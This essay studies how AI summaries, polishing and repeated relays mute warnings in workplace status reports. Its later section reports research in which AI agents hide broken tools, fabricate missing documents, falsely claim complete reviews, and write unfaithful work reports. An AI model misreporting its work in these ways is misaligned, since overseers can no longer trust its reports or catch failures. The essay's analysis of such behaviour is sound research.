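A summary can also make trouble sound less urgent by obscuring who is worried. A person who checked 880 summary sentences against the original articles found inaccuracies in 163. In 51 of those, the summary credited a statement or action to the wrong people, often because it had merged claims by different speakers. Only nine contained an invented claim. In a status report, the same kind of error could turn "the engineer doubts the date and the team lead thinks it is achievable" into "the team thinks the date is achievable, with some doubts". The reader would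 still see the doubts but would not learn that they came from the engineer who ran the tests.

### Summaries that sound more alarming than the source

Summaries can also sound more alarming than the original. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries all did, and 159 neutral articles whose summaries were all negative. The summaries had compressed criticism into blunt statements and dropped the hedges and mitigating details around it, mostly without inventing anything. One article opened by saying that a fire was under control and then described how it started. Its summaries put the outbreak first, which made the event sound more frightening.

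A summary could distort a status report in the same way. "We fixed the login fault on Thursday, after it locked out some test users on Monday" might become "A login fault locked out users on Monday. The team has since fixed it." An executive who read only the first sentence of each item would think the fault was still there.

False alarms like this could matter more in status reports than in news, because most status reports are calm, whereas more than three-quarters of the articles in the audit expressed some fear. Suppose an executive receives summaries of 100 reports, ten of them alarmed, and the audit's rates for fear apply. About two of the ten alarmed reports would sound less alarmed, and ten or eleven of the 90 calm ones would acquire some alarm. More than half of the summaries that sounded alarmed would then be of calm reports. The executive might learn to discount all alarm, including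 the engineer's.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The AI labels for fear matched human labels only 74% of the time, so some of the fear that seemed to be added or removed must be labelling errors. Products also differ. Edge added fear to 6% of the articles that had none, which would mean about five false alarms in the example instead of ten or eleven.

Older models also made some texts sound more negative and others less so. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. Depending on the model, 7.3% to 8.6% of the interview summaries turned a neutral interview negative, and 8.9% to 13.1%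 turned a negative one neutral. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, and changes between positive and negative were rare.

These models seem to have toned down both praise and criticism. A summarizer that did the same to status reports would make it harder for an executive to tell a failing project from a thriving one, even if it had no particular bias against bad news.

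Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, one of which lowers the probability that the model will choose words with negative associations. That might correct a summarizer that makes interviews sound too gloomy, but it would be a mistake for status reports, where those words often convey the warning.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that AI summaries are simply flatter. The study examined news summaries by 27 models for framing, which means steering a reader's interpretation through what a text stresses and leaves out. The models' summaries often contained more framing than human-written ones, particularly on science and public health. But framing can make a story more or less worrying, so this result does not show whether a summarizer would make a warning sound more or less urgent.

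The most direct evidence that summaries strengthen bad news came from a paper that has since been withdrawn. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures exaggerated the original tone, making positive documents more positive and negative ones more negative. Company disclosures are closer to status reports than news is, and the finding suggested that a summarizer might bring out trouble that managers had hidden in long documents. The authors withdrew the paper in October 2025 because one of them had tried and failed to replicate its key results. The failed replication does not mean that summaries mute such documents.

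### When AI also writes the report

Many people use AI to polish a report before anyone summarizes it, and polishing can also remove signals of urgency. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) had four small AI models polish thousands of tweets, online comments, requests and short essays, with the instruction "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." Other AI models, standing in for human readers, then judged how hostile, polite or distressed each writer was, and the researchers compared those judgments with human ratings of the originals.

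Llama-3.1-8B edited most heavily, changing 36% of the wording. It deleted exclamation marks from 71% of the messages that had them and intensifiers, such as "really", from 65%. After its edits, the reader model kept only 42% of its ability to rank comments by hostility, but 86% of its ability to rank essays by distress. Qwen3-14B edited least, changing 10% of the wording and preserving almost everything. The loss depended on how much of a message the model rewrote and which feeling the message expressed.

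Llama's polished essays came across as more distressed than the originals, which seems to conflict with *Lost in Smoothing*. But the increase was 0.61 standard deviations at the calm end of the scale and 0.27 at the distressed end, so the gap between calm and distressed writers narrowed. In both cases the person in real trouble stands out less, either because the software firm's reports muted the desperate or because polishing made everybody sound somewhat upset. The essays were reactions to news stories, and nobody has tested whether polishing reports of blocked work has the same effect.

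Urgency at work often comes out as frustration, which may resemble the hostility that polishing removes. Chen and Chen simulated a reader who ranks writers by hostility after half of them have polished their text with Llama. Among the most hostile tenth of writers, the ranking caught 73% of those who wrote unaided and 6% of those who used Llama. By analogy, an executive who chooses which projects to visit by how exasperated their authors sound might keep visiting the projects whose authors don't use AI.

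When Chen and Chen told an AI reader that a model had polished the messages and asked it to judge the original writer, it recovered only 6% of the ability to detect hostility it had lost to polishing. Training a reader on polished text recovered 39%. Polishing could make two very different comments nearly identical, and then no reader can tell them apart.

A text can become more emotional and still lose a warning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had AI models revise essays about self-driving cars. The revisions increased positive wording by 37% to 54% and negative wording by 24% to 38%, while people's own revisions changed little. In one example, the model removed the mention of the cars' drawbacks, which a count of emotional words would have missed.

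The section of a US company's filings that lists what could go wrong is the nearest business equivalent to a warning in a status report. In Esade's *When AI writes risk*, Giulia Redigolo, an accounting researcher at the business school, describes a study with Niccolò Marcarini of more than 5 million sentences from these sections, published between 2019 and 2024. The share or number of AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The study covers the use of AI to draft these sections, not to summarize them.

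Sections with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardized, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. Investors traded less after these filings, and prices reacted more weakly and slowly in the minutes that followed. Redigolo suggests that new information may be harder to spot in text that resembles other filings, or that investors may have stopped reading such sections closely because they expect to learn little.

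A third explanation is that companies with nothing new to disclose rely more on AI, in which case the lack of news would explain both the dull prose and the weak reaction. The study also found no clear decline in how efficiently prices reflected information overall. Still, Redigolo suggests asking whether a company's risks have changed more than its description of them has, and that advice carries over well to status reports. If the failover tests passed in January and failed in February, but the risk paragraph is almost the same in both months, somebody should ask why.

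### Whether a calmer warning gets a better hearing

A defender of AI summaries could reply that muting emotion helps, because readers of an angry message may argue about its tone or dismiss its author as difficult instead of focusing on the failed tests.

In two online studies reported in *The influence on perceptions of truthfulness of the emotional expressions*, people with work experience watched videos of an inquiry into an organizational failure. They rated a man who showed anger or shame as less truthful than one who showed no emotion, whatever he blamed for the failure. If executives react to written warnings the same way, they may find a calmer summary more credible. That could make them less likely to ignore it, since Cuellar's experiments suggest that decision-makers more often ignore bad news from people they find less credible. But viewers may suspect the emotions of a man explaining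 a past failure because he has a reason to protect himself, and an engineer warning of a future failure is in a different position.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *The Surprising Power of Sadness*, people read about conflicts at work and predicted how much various responses would change the other person's behaviour. They expected anger to change it most, sadness less, and no response least. These were predictions about imagined conflicts, and changing a colleague's behaviour differs from persuading an executive to move a launch date.

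*Lost in Smoothing* should count for more than either of these because it measured what people did at work. In that study, calmer descriptions of trouble attracted less help. Colleagues who do not find a message urgent can get on with something else without having to dismiss it.

The reply is right about anger and wrong about urgency, because a warning can be calm and urgent at once. Both of these invented summaries are free of emotion:

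- Failover issues are under investigation, and the team has requested network support.
- Failover failed both tests and payments could stop. Unless a network specialist joins by 20 February, the engineer does not expect to make 1 March.

The second gives an executive a reason to act this week. The first is easy to ignore because it is vague, and adding "unfortunately" would not help much.

### Stating urgency as a fact

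A summarizer could therefore turn signals of urgency into explicit statements. An instruction might read: "For each problem, give the author's level of concern, the help they have asked for and how often, and the date after which help would come too late." For the payment note, the summary might then include "The engineer is very worried and has asked the network team for help three times without an answer." A claim-by-claim check could compare that statement with the source, as it would any other. Nobody appears to have tested such an instruction on status reports.

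A general request to keep the tone looks less promising. When Chen and Chen asked models to preserve each writer's exact tone and emotional intensity, one model did not follow the instruction and another followed it by leaving the text almost unchanged. A summarizer that has to cut seven pages to one cannot do that.

An AI summary can also quote a report directly. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared ways of shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. AI summaries contained significantly fewer emotional words, and fewer expressions of both doubt and certainty. Retrieving relevant passages did not significantly change the expressions of doubt or certainty. Spoken Japanese about health is very different from an English project report, but the comparison suggests that a short quotation, such as "I'm really worried about this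 one", may preserve concern that a paraphrase would weaken.

Once report writers saw that phrases like "very worried" reached the executive, they might use them every week. For context, a summarizer with access to old reports could add that this engineer has not raised an alarm in the past year, or has raised one in each of the last ten reports.

None of this would replace the conversations that Duan and colleagues found missing. If the engineer agrees, the summary could include the engineer's name beside the warning so that the executive knows whom to call.

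## What happens to one warning when reports are merged and summarized again

Relays merge the engineer's note about the payment system with other teams' notes and summarize the result again before it reaches the executive. Once the notes are merged, the warning has to share space in the summary with everything the other teams wrote. At each further summary, a relay that never saw the original note could cut the warning.

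### One warning among forty calm reports

Suppose a summarizer has to turn 41 team reports into one page of 300 words. Forty teams have written that all is well, several of them mentioning final tests, and the payment team has written about failover. Here are openings for two possible pages, both invented:

> Nearly all teams are on schedule for their March dates. Remaining work is mainly final testing.

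> Failover failed twice; payments could stop. The other forty teams report no problems.

A claim-by-claim check would probably pass both versions. The first version had room for the second version's six-word warning, because an equal share of 300 words is about seven words per report.

A more likely explanation is that the easiest way to condense many texts is to find what they have in common. Forty remarks about being on schedule become a theme, which gets the opening sentence. The failed tests appear in one report and fit no theme. The summarizer can give them their own sentence or fold them into the nearest theme, where they become "final testing".

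Repetition is a fair guide to importance when all the texts are about the same thing. If forty critics admire a film and one dislikes it, most readers mainly want to know that critics admire it. But the other forty teams have not tested the payment system, so their reports are no evidence about failover and do not count against the engineer's warning.

Repetition can also help bad news reach the top. If six teams each mention in passing that the network team never answers, the merged summary may present this as a theme, and the executive learns of a staff shortage that no single report would have made clear. Merging therefore probably favours problems that many people report over problems that only one person has noticed.

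### Majority and minority views

Researchers have mostly studied this problem with reviews and opinions. In *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, Lei, Song and colleagues (2024) scored Amazon reviews and their summaries from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). When most customers liked a product, the older summarizing systems tended to write summaries that were too positive and neglected the complaints. Summaries by CopyCat, one of these systems, differed from the reviews by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.17 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for summaries that people wrote.

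Lei and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.15 in a smaller model by rewarding it for matching the balance of the reviews. That goal is sensible for product reviews, but a good merged status report has to be more negative overall than its sources. If it matched the balance of forty reassuring reports and one warning, it would sound positive.

Newer models differ widely in how they treat minority views. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, had models merge critics' reviews of films, and another model scored from 1 to 10 how well each summary preserved the contrast between critics. GPT-5 scored 6.66 and a small Qwen model scored 6.68, while two small Llama models scored 3.25 and 1.18, so model size doesn't fully explain the differences. The researchers also read summaries for 50 films themselves and found that GPT-5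 separated majority from minority views most systematically, while the Llama models often flattened the disagreement.

Aghaebe and colleagues improved the weak models' results by merging the critics' verdicts for them. Their system recorded each critic's verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing, then calculated the overall verdict that disagreed least with the critics as a group. The model only had to put that verdict into words. The smallest Llama model's score rose from 1.18 to 6.42. A company could also record each report in its own table row before anyone writes a summary, but it should not calculate an overall verdict this way, because one alarmed report among forty calm ones would produce a calm verdict.

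Summaries by stronger models still represent minority opinions slightly less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarizing 1,000 Americans' opinions about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI is changing life. A scoring model trained on human ratings estimated, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion. The opinions of people who believed most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Opinions that software identified as unusual in content scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups differed by at most 0.002.

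These gaps are small, but they are averages over many opinions, so they could hide the complete loss of a few. The researchers also noticed that people who felt they were in a minority often expressed themselves less confidently, which may make their views easier to overlook. The same may happen to a warning from an engineer who has to write "we have not found the cause."

### Merging the problems separately

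A company can reduce most of this competition by merging problems separately from progress. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes a similar method for debates. A model extracts the positions, issues, arguments and proposals from summaries of the speeches, summarizes each kind separately, and then combines the four. For status reports, a summarizer could first list every problem in the 41 reports and then condense that list into its own part of the page, where the failover tests would compete for space only with other problems.

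This works badly if every team routinely lists two trivial risks, because the failover tests become one item among more than eighty. It also depends on the summarizer recognizing a problem even when the report softens it. Many organizations already put a "risks" heading in their report templates, which should make the extraction easier.

A company can also check what a merged page has left out. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a method for summarizing large collections of documents that lists the points missing from the merged summary and feeds them back in. The number of missing points stayed high and tended to rise from one pass to the next. This was partly because the check was deliberately strict, but the model also rewrote its summaries from scratch on every pass, so it could lose a point it had just restored. For a status report, it would be safer to print the missing warnings below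 the finished page than to ask for a new page that includes them.

### A hundred relays in a row

The fullest study of repeated summarizing by AI is *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026). The researchers gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only that message, with the same instruction, and this continued for 100 relays. A last copy then rewrote the message for a human reader. The researchers ran each chain 100 times.

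One text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's $4.7 million plan to renovate three libraries. Of the 26 details the researchers tracked, an average of 8.8 (34%) survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 relays. The text shrank to about 50 words. The city's name survived in every run, while hedges and claims disappeared fastest.

In the article, a councilman who voted against the plan calls its timeline unrealistic and its budget likely to increase, and the mayor acknowledges concerns about competing priorities. Of the five claims and hedges on the researchers' list, four express doubt about the project and one is praise from the library director, so the details that disappeared fastest were mostly warnings. The experiment cannot show whether they disappeared because they were bad news or because they were one person's qualified opinion, but early warnings in status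 reports are often both.

Ghafouri and Ferrara used other texts to follow certainty, argument and emotion:

- **Certainty.** Ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absurdly confident, scoring 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 relays all of them were close to 4.4. In the payment note, this would make "will probably go live" firmer and "payments would stop" milder, and both changes favour launching.
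- **Arguments.** Some texts combined four arguments about a public controversy, two that people tend to find persuasive and two that are valid but less striking. The persuasive ones kept 25% of their key phrases and the others 14%, and it made little difference which side an argument supported. An argument that denser housing would cut car emissions kept 34% when it travelled alone and 14% when it travelled with three others.
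- **Emotion.** Posts about changing jobs ranged from flat to overwhelmed. On a 7-point scale of intensity, the two most emotional posts fell from 6.75 to 3.65 and from 5.05 to 1.50, while a moderately emotional one fell only from 4.02 to 3.17.

The result for arguments suggests that a warning meant to pass through several summaries should state the consequence directly. Readers of the emissions argument have to follow several steps, from density to driving to carbon. An executive who doesn't know what failover is would also need several steps to see why "failover failed" matters, but could understand "payments could stop" without them.

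A post by someone terrified of having made a mistake still came across as anxious in 96% of runs after 100 relays. When the last copy of the model rewrote it for a human reader, that share fell to 27%, and most of the rest came across as hopeful. Summaries of status reports are usually meant for people, so a model might make this change at the first relay instead of the last. But the change may be a way of consoling a frightened person who is moving to a new city, and a model may not soften a report of a failed test in the same way.

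Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed the original and relayed texts to people, about 200 for each kind of text. Those who read the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the relayed version. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who had objected. With the sweetener texts, readers found the relayed versions more credible than the originals, whether the original was timid or overconfident. The timid text's credibility rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 on a 7-point scale.

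Recall fell and credibility rose for different texts, so these results do not show that readers trusted an article that had lost its facts. Readers rated the relayed library article as less informative. An executive would have less reason to suspect a page condensed from 41 reports, because it can be full of facts and still lack the important one.

### The first few relays

Most organizations have perhaps three to six layers between the person who does the work and the person who can stop it, so the first few relays in a hundred-relay chain matter more than the last. Ghafouri and Ferrara calculated how many relays it took for half of each kind of detail to disappear. The table matches these kinds, by rough analogy, to the parts of the engineer's note.

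| Part of the note | Nearest kind of detail | Relays until half had gone |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | Hedge | 1 |
| Payments would stop | Claim | 1 |
| Nobody has found the cause | Claim | 1 |
| 1 March | Date | 7 to 57 |
| Two tests | Quantity | More than 100 |

If the analogy holds, an executive three relays up will probably read that the payment system launches on 1 March after two tests. But a failed test is more concrete than a councilman's opinion, so it may last through more relays than the table suggests. The emotional scores are less informative about short chains because the researchers first measured them after the tenth relay. At that point, the anxious posts still came across as anxious in every run.

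Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the loss. The researchers told the model to share only "the important parts", without saying what was important or how long the message should be. They also did not compare the chain with a single summary of the same final length. A model that cut 195 words to 50 in one step would have lost many of the 26 details too.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a more recent experiment, had a much better result on chains of realistic length. It passed messages through up to six relays with an instruction to reproduce the content faithfully. It found no telephone effect with a strong model, but with a weak one, the amount that survived depended heavily on the format of the message. This matters for a company that uses a cheap model for routine merging and saves a better one for the executive's page.

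In the same experiment, the researchers tested whether later relays repair mistakes by planting a wrong name halfway along chains of the weak model. The wrong name was still there at the sixth relay in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. If one summary in the middle of a hierarchy turns "failover failed" into "failover passed", the layers above will probably repeat the error.

In those relays, models only had to restate a message, which is much easier than cutting seven pages to one. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) also warns that telling models to pass a message on "as accurately as possible" may make them look more reliable than they are without the instruction. That is a fair objection to a study of how models behave if left alone, but it is closer to good news for a company, which can easily add the instruction.

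Recent models still lose information at handovers. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), AI agents explored simulated worlds, and each left a short account for its successor. All six models tested lost information this way. A chain of eight agents got about as far as a single agent had after four lives, so roughly half of the chain's experience was wasted.

### When people shorten each other's summaries

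People also lose a great deal of information when they summarize one another's summaries. The best experiment on such chains is in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019), which used 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. Online workers shortened them to 1,000 characters, then 500, 250, 125 and finally 64, and each worker saw only the previous person's summary. Other workers summarized the original abstracts directly at the same five lengths, a comparison that Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment lacks. Any extra loss in the chain must therefore come from repeated summarizing rather than from length.

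The chain of summaries did worst on the most important fact, the study's conclusion, which it conveyed correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. It preserved facts about the participants better. Of the facts that survived intact at 64 characters, 29% concerned the participants and 4% the conclusion, compared with 14% and 13% in the direct summaries.

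One abstract reported that coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but that the relationship reversed once the researchers allowed for smoking and other differences. As the summaries in one chain got shorter, the reversal became harder to follow, and the last summary contradicted the paper.

These losses resemble the ones in the AI chains, where places and sums of money survived longer than the doubts about them. The workers were unfamiliar with the subject, however, whereas a programme manager knows what failover is. But expertise seems to help only at the start. Workers who did well on a test of medical knowledge lost fewer facts when they summarized the original abstract, but in the chains their knowledge made no significant difference to how many facts survived. If someone leaves out that the cause is unknown, a manager further up won't see that in the summary, however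 much they know about the subject.

Summarizing in steps can also help preserve facts. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked only at summaries that followed the best summary from the previous step, these preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as direct summaries did, though they preserved conclusions less well. A clear 500-character text is easier to condense than 2,000 characters of jargon. This gives a company a reason to use its best summarizer, human or AI, at the bottom of the hierarchy.

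### Whether relays prefer bad news

Some evidence suggests that a warning is more likely than good news to survive repeated summarizing. In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran transmission chains with a language model and found that it tended to preserve negative information over positive, as people do. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), which summarizes their result, adds that the preference remains even after developers train such models to avoid toxic content. A summarizer with this preference might pick the one alarming report out of the 41.

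Acerbi and Stubbersfield studied which information survives, while Ghafouri and Ferrara studied how strongly a message expresses a feeling it still contains. Their results can therefore both hold, even though Ghafouri and Ferrara found that strong emotion faded and negative posts drifted towards neutral. An account of trouble can outlast an account of success and still sound milder at every step. Browser summaries of news similarly kept the fear in most articles but muted it where it was strongest.

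One of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts fits the older finding. It set out four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The argument about physical safety kept 29% of its key phrases when relayed with the other three and 28% when relayed alone. People who read the relayed text also gave safety more weight than people who read the original. But the free speech argument also survived alongside the others, so both may have lasted because they are persuasive, rather than the safety argument lasting because it is about danger.

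Developers have changed how they train language models a great deal since 2023, so a preference found in one old model may be weaker or stronger now. Testing a chain of summaries on status reports that contain matched good and bad news would settle the matter, but nobody has done this yet. Until someone does, a company should not count on its summarizer to favour warnings.

### Keeping the original within reach

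Some of the loss is avoidable. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back, repeating the process up to 100 times. By the end of one chain through Thai, a news item about a lorry driver's fine had become a story about a car receiving compensation. Texts translated through French became distorted much more slowly. The researchers reduced distortion by using prompts that gave the model less freedom and by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

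Giving each relay access to the source addresses the problem more directly. In the experiment with the simulated worlds, letting the agent that wrote the note read the full record recovered most of the lost information. According to *SPD-RAG* (2026), Ou and Lapata found in 2025 that merging summaries of summaries can amplify invented content, and they proposed replacing the intermediate summaries with relevant passages from the source. The SPD-RAG system adopts this idea. In the company with 343 engineers, the executive's summarizer could read the programme managers' seven pages and then look up the engineers' notes behind every date and status in them.

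Independent summaries of the same source also help. In Lee and colleagues' study of investment decisions, merging the summaries of two different models cut decision flips on company filings from 31.5% to 25.6%. Summarizing a document in pieces and joining the results barely helped with the filings (30.1%) and raised flips on the earnings calls from 24.9% to 29.8%. Merging therefore seems to help when two models have read the same text, because one may keep what the other dropped. It doesn't seem to help when each has read only a part, as each relay does in most hierarchies.

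Summaries pile up over time as well as over layers. Many teams keep a running summary and have a model update it every week, which means that the model rewrites January's warning in every later week. *ConCise* (2026) sets out why this is worse than it looks, using a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If nobody reports the problem again, then:

> information about the warning in this week's summary ≤ information about it in last week's summary

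Once a summary drops a detail, rewriting that summary can't restore it. *ConCise* avoids repeated loss by adding each new conclusion to a list and never rewriting the old ones. For status reports, this would mean attaching a list of open warnings, each kept in its author's words, to the weekly summary. The list will grow, so someone has to be able to remove items. For the failover tests, that should be the engineer who reported them or someone who has seen them pass.

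## The argument that a machine has no reason to hide bad news

Managers soften bad news partly to protect their careers, and a summarizer has no career. A company that puts one in the programme manager's place might therefore expect to hear about trouble sooner. The argument behind that expectation has five premises:

1. Bad news gets lost mainly because messengers protect themselves.
2. A summarizer has no career to protect.
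3. People will tell it things they would not tell a boss, or it can read the raw records of their work.
4. It passes on what it receives.
5. The reader acts on what arrives.

The claims about self-protection and careers explain why a summarizer might do better than the programme manager, but the executive benefits only if the argument's other claims are also true. Even a perfectly faithful summarizer cannot help if the engineer wrote only "launch 1 March" or if nobody reads the summary.

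### Why messengers slant what they pass on

Messengers have some reason to fear blame. In *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain* (Manis, Cornell and Moore, 1974), 24 students who favoured legalizing marijuana listened to recordings of people summarizing speeches on the subject. Although the experimenters made it clear that the summarizers were passing on somebody else's speech, the students rated them as less likable, intelligent and mature when the speech opposed legalization or took no side. The content of the speech affected the ratings slightly more than the summarizer's own opinion did.

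The surveys of project managers fit this, since managers slanted their reports more when the executive had more power over their careers. But two other experiments by Manis and colleagues suggest that self-protection isn't the only reason people slant what they pass on. In one, 96 women students heard a neutral talk about legalization, then had to summarize it, without warning, for a discussion partner. The partner, actually a taped voice, had supposedly been unable to make out the recording and had said she was for or against legalization. Judges listened to the summaries and guessed what view the original talk had taken. The partner's opinion made no clear difference when students summarized the talk at once, but their summaries leaned towards it when they first sat through about 12 minutes of other talks.

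If the students were trying to win the partner's favour, their summaries should have leaned further towards the opinion of a partner they liked. Manis and colleagues tested this with another 96 women, telling some that they would get on with the partner and others that they would not. The summaries again leaned towards the partner's opinion, but no further when the students had been told they would get on with her. This is weak evidence, because those students did not rate her much more highly than the others did. Still, some of the slant may come from how people remember a message.

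A programme manager may leave out failed tests because of fear, forgetfulness or lack of space. Replacing the manager with a summarizer removes the fear, and also the forgetting if the summarizer receives the full report, but space is still limited. The argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Self-protection causes some of the loss, probably most on large projects with powerful sponsors, and a summarizer with no career to protect could prevent that part.

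### Who writes the instructions

The person who sets up a summarizer might have a reason to hide bad news, such as a bonus that depends on an on-time launch, even though the summarizer has none. That person decides which reports it reads, how long the summary should be and what the instruction asks for. If the programme manager sets it up, and the manager's unit looks bad when failover fails, an instruction such as "summarize progress and next steps in a constructive tone" can soften the engineer's warning without the manager editing or even reading it.

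Softening of this kind is also easier to deny. If a programme manager deletes two failed tests from a draft, somebody could later discover it, but a manager who gave the software a general instruction earlier can blame the software. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) held six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed short stories about AI agents trained to stand in for a manager. One worker thought such an agent "gives people something to blame", and a manager worried that nobody would take responsibility for the result if it distorted a message.

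A summarizer's instructions are written down, so they are easier to check than a manager's motives. An auditor can read them, run the same reports through the summarizer with "progress and next steps" changed to "risks and open problems", and compare the two summaries. The executive's settings need the same scrutiny. An executive who asks an assistant to "show me only what needs my decision" has told it to leave out most early warnings, which seldom need a decision yet.

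A summarizer's lack of a career therefore counts in its favour only if whoever controls its settings has no stake in how the project looks. For the payment system, that could be a project office that serves every programme in the company and uses the same instruction for all of them.

### AI agents that report on their own work

Companies also give tasks to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through many steps and then report on what they did. Agents have no careers to protect either, yet their reports are often not frank. This suggests that career concerns don't cause most of the distortion in status reports.

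In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues gave agents built on 11 models tasks that they could not complete as asked, without pressuring them to hide the failure. In one set of tasks, an agent had to answer a question from a file, but the tool for reading the file was broken. The agents failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In other tasks, some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves and saved it under the requested name.

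Those models are more than a year old, but newer ones also overstate what they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it misled the reader, either by claiming the review was complete or by not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates do not describe all work.

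Evidence from ordinary use is less extreme but supports the same conclusion. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that agents had written for software developers and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the agent's own records. They also studied 339 claims that agents, after a user objected, had admitted were wrong or unsupported, and 69% overstated success.

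Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible. Developers reward agents for good results, but an evaluator who relies on the final report may reward a convincing report instead of good work. An agent that admits a gap could then score lower than one that claims to have finished. The researchers did not test this explanation, but if it is right, training affects an agent's reports much as career incentives affect a subordinate's.

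When Guo and colleagues stopped requiring answers in a fixed format, three of the models failed to report a problem in 47.5–72.5% of cases, down from 87.5–95%. A status report template with boxes for a date, a colour and a percentage complete is also a fixed format, and an agent may fill in the boxes without mentioning that a test never ran. An explicit instruction not to guess and to report anything unusual cut the failure rate from 64–83% to 25–50%. A company should give its agents that instruction but should not rely on it alone.

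Bad news can also get lost between agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. The task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No software could meet both the safety target and the cost target that the researchers set. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Claude Opus 4.6, and about 5 or less for two less capable models.

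Much of the gap arose because the programmer agents kept to their own modules. Teams tested the whole system less often, discovered harm to patients less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. Requiring the programmers to pass safety concerns up to the project manager did not close the gap. Such a rule probably achieves little when nobody has run the test that would reveal a problem. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models and measured the quality of the software, not the honesty of reports.

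Unlike all these agents, a model that condenses an engineer's note about failed tests is not reporting its own failure. It may well describe other people's trouble more frankly than gaps in its own work. That advantage helps little when agents also wrote the reports it condenses. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Subagents are helpers to which an agent delegates part of a task. When the researchers required delegation, agents covered more of the files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

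### Whether people are franker with a machine

Participants in workshops run by Hu and colleagues hoped that an AI stand-in would carry concerns upward more impartially than a person. One manager said workers have requests they do "not dare to say" directly, and a worker imagined the agent as a safer way to raise concerns. Another worker had struggled to explain her visa deadlines to a manager, who then had to explain them to his own manager and to human resources. Participants thought an agent could pass the details up intact and spare her the repetition. Another manager suggested that an agent might meet with small groups before a company assembly to find out what troubled them.

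These are hopes about fictional agents, and the workshops did not measure whether anyone disclosed more. Participants also had doubts. Two workers expected to be unsure whether an agent had conveyed their contributions faithfully, and managers worried that staff would feel watched. One worker wanted an agent to polish documents before the manager saw them, which could become a new way to soften bad news. Another pointed out that weekly updates are a chance to impress the boss, which is a motive for writing a rosy report whether a person or a model condenses it.

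An agent that resembles the boss is also an odd choice to confide in, because an engineer who tells it about a failed test has in effect told the boss. One manager nevertheless expected people to be more open with such an agent than with a generic assistant because they know the person behind it. An independent channel seems more promising, though the hotline survey that favoured chatbots measured how comfortable people felt, not what they went on to report.

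People may also learn to write for the machine. Automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with more machine readers wrote filings that algorithms would rate as less negative. To link the change to machine readers, the paper used the 2011 publication of research on negative words in financial texts and the 2018 arrival of BERT, an early language model, both of which altered how software judges tone. The effect was stronger where companies had more to gain from managing their tone or faced less risk of lawsuits. An earlier version of the paper also reported that executives at companies with more machine readers sounded more positive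 and excited to software that analyses speech.

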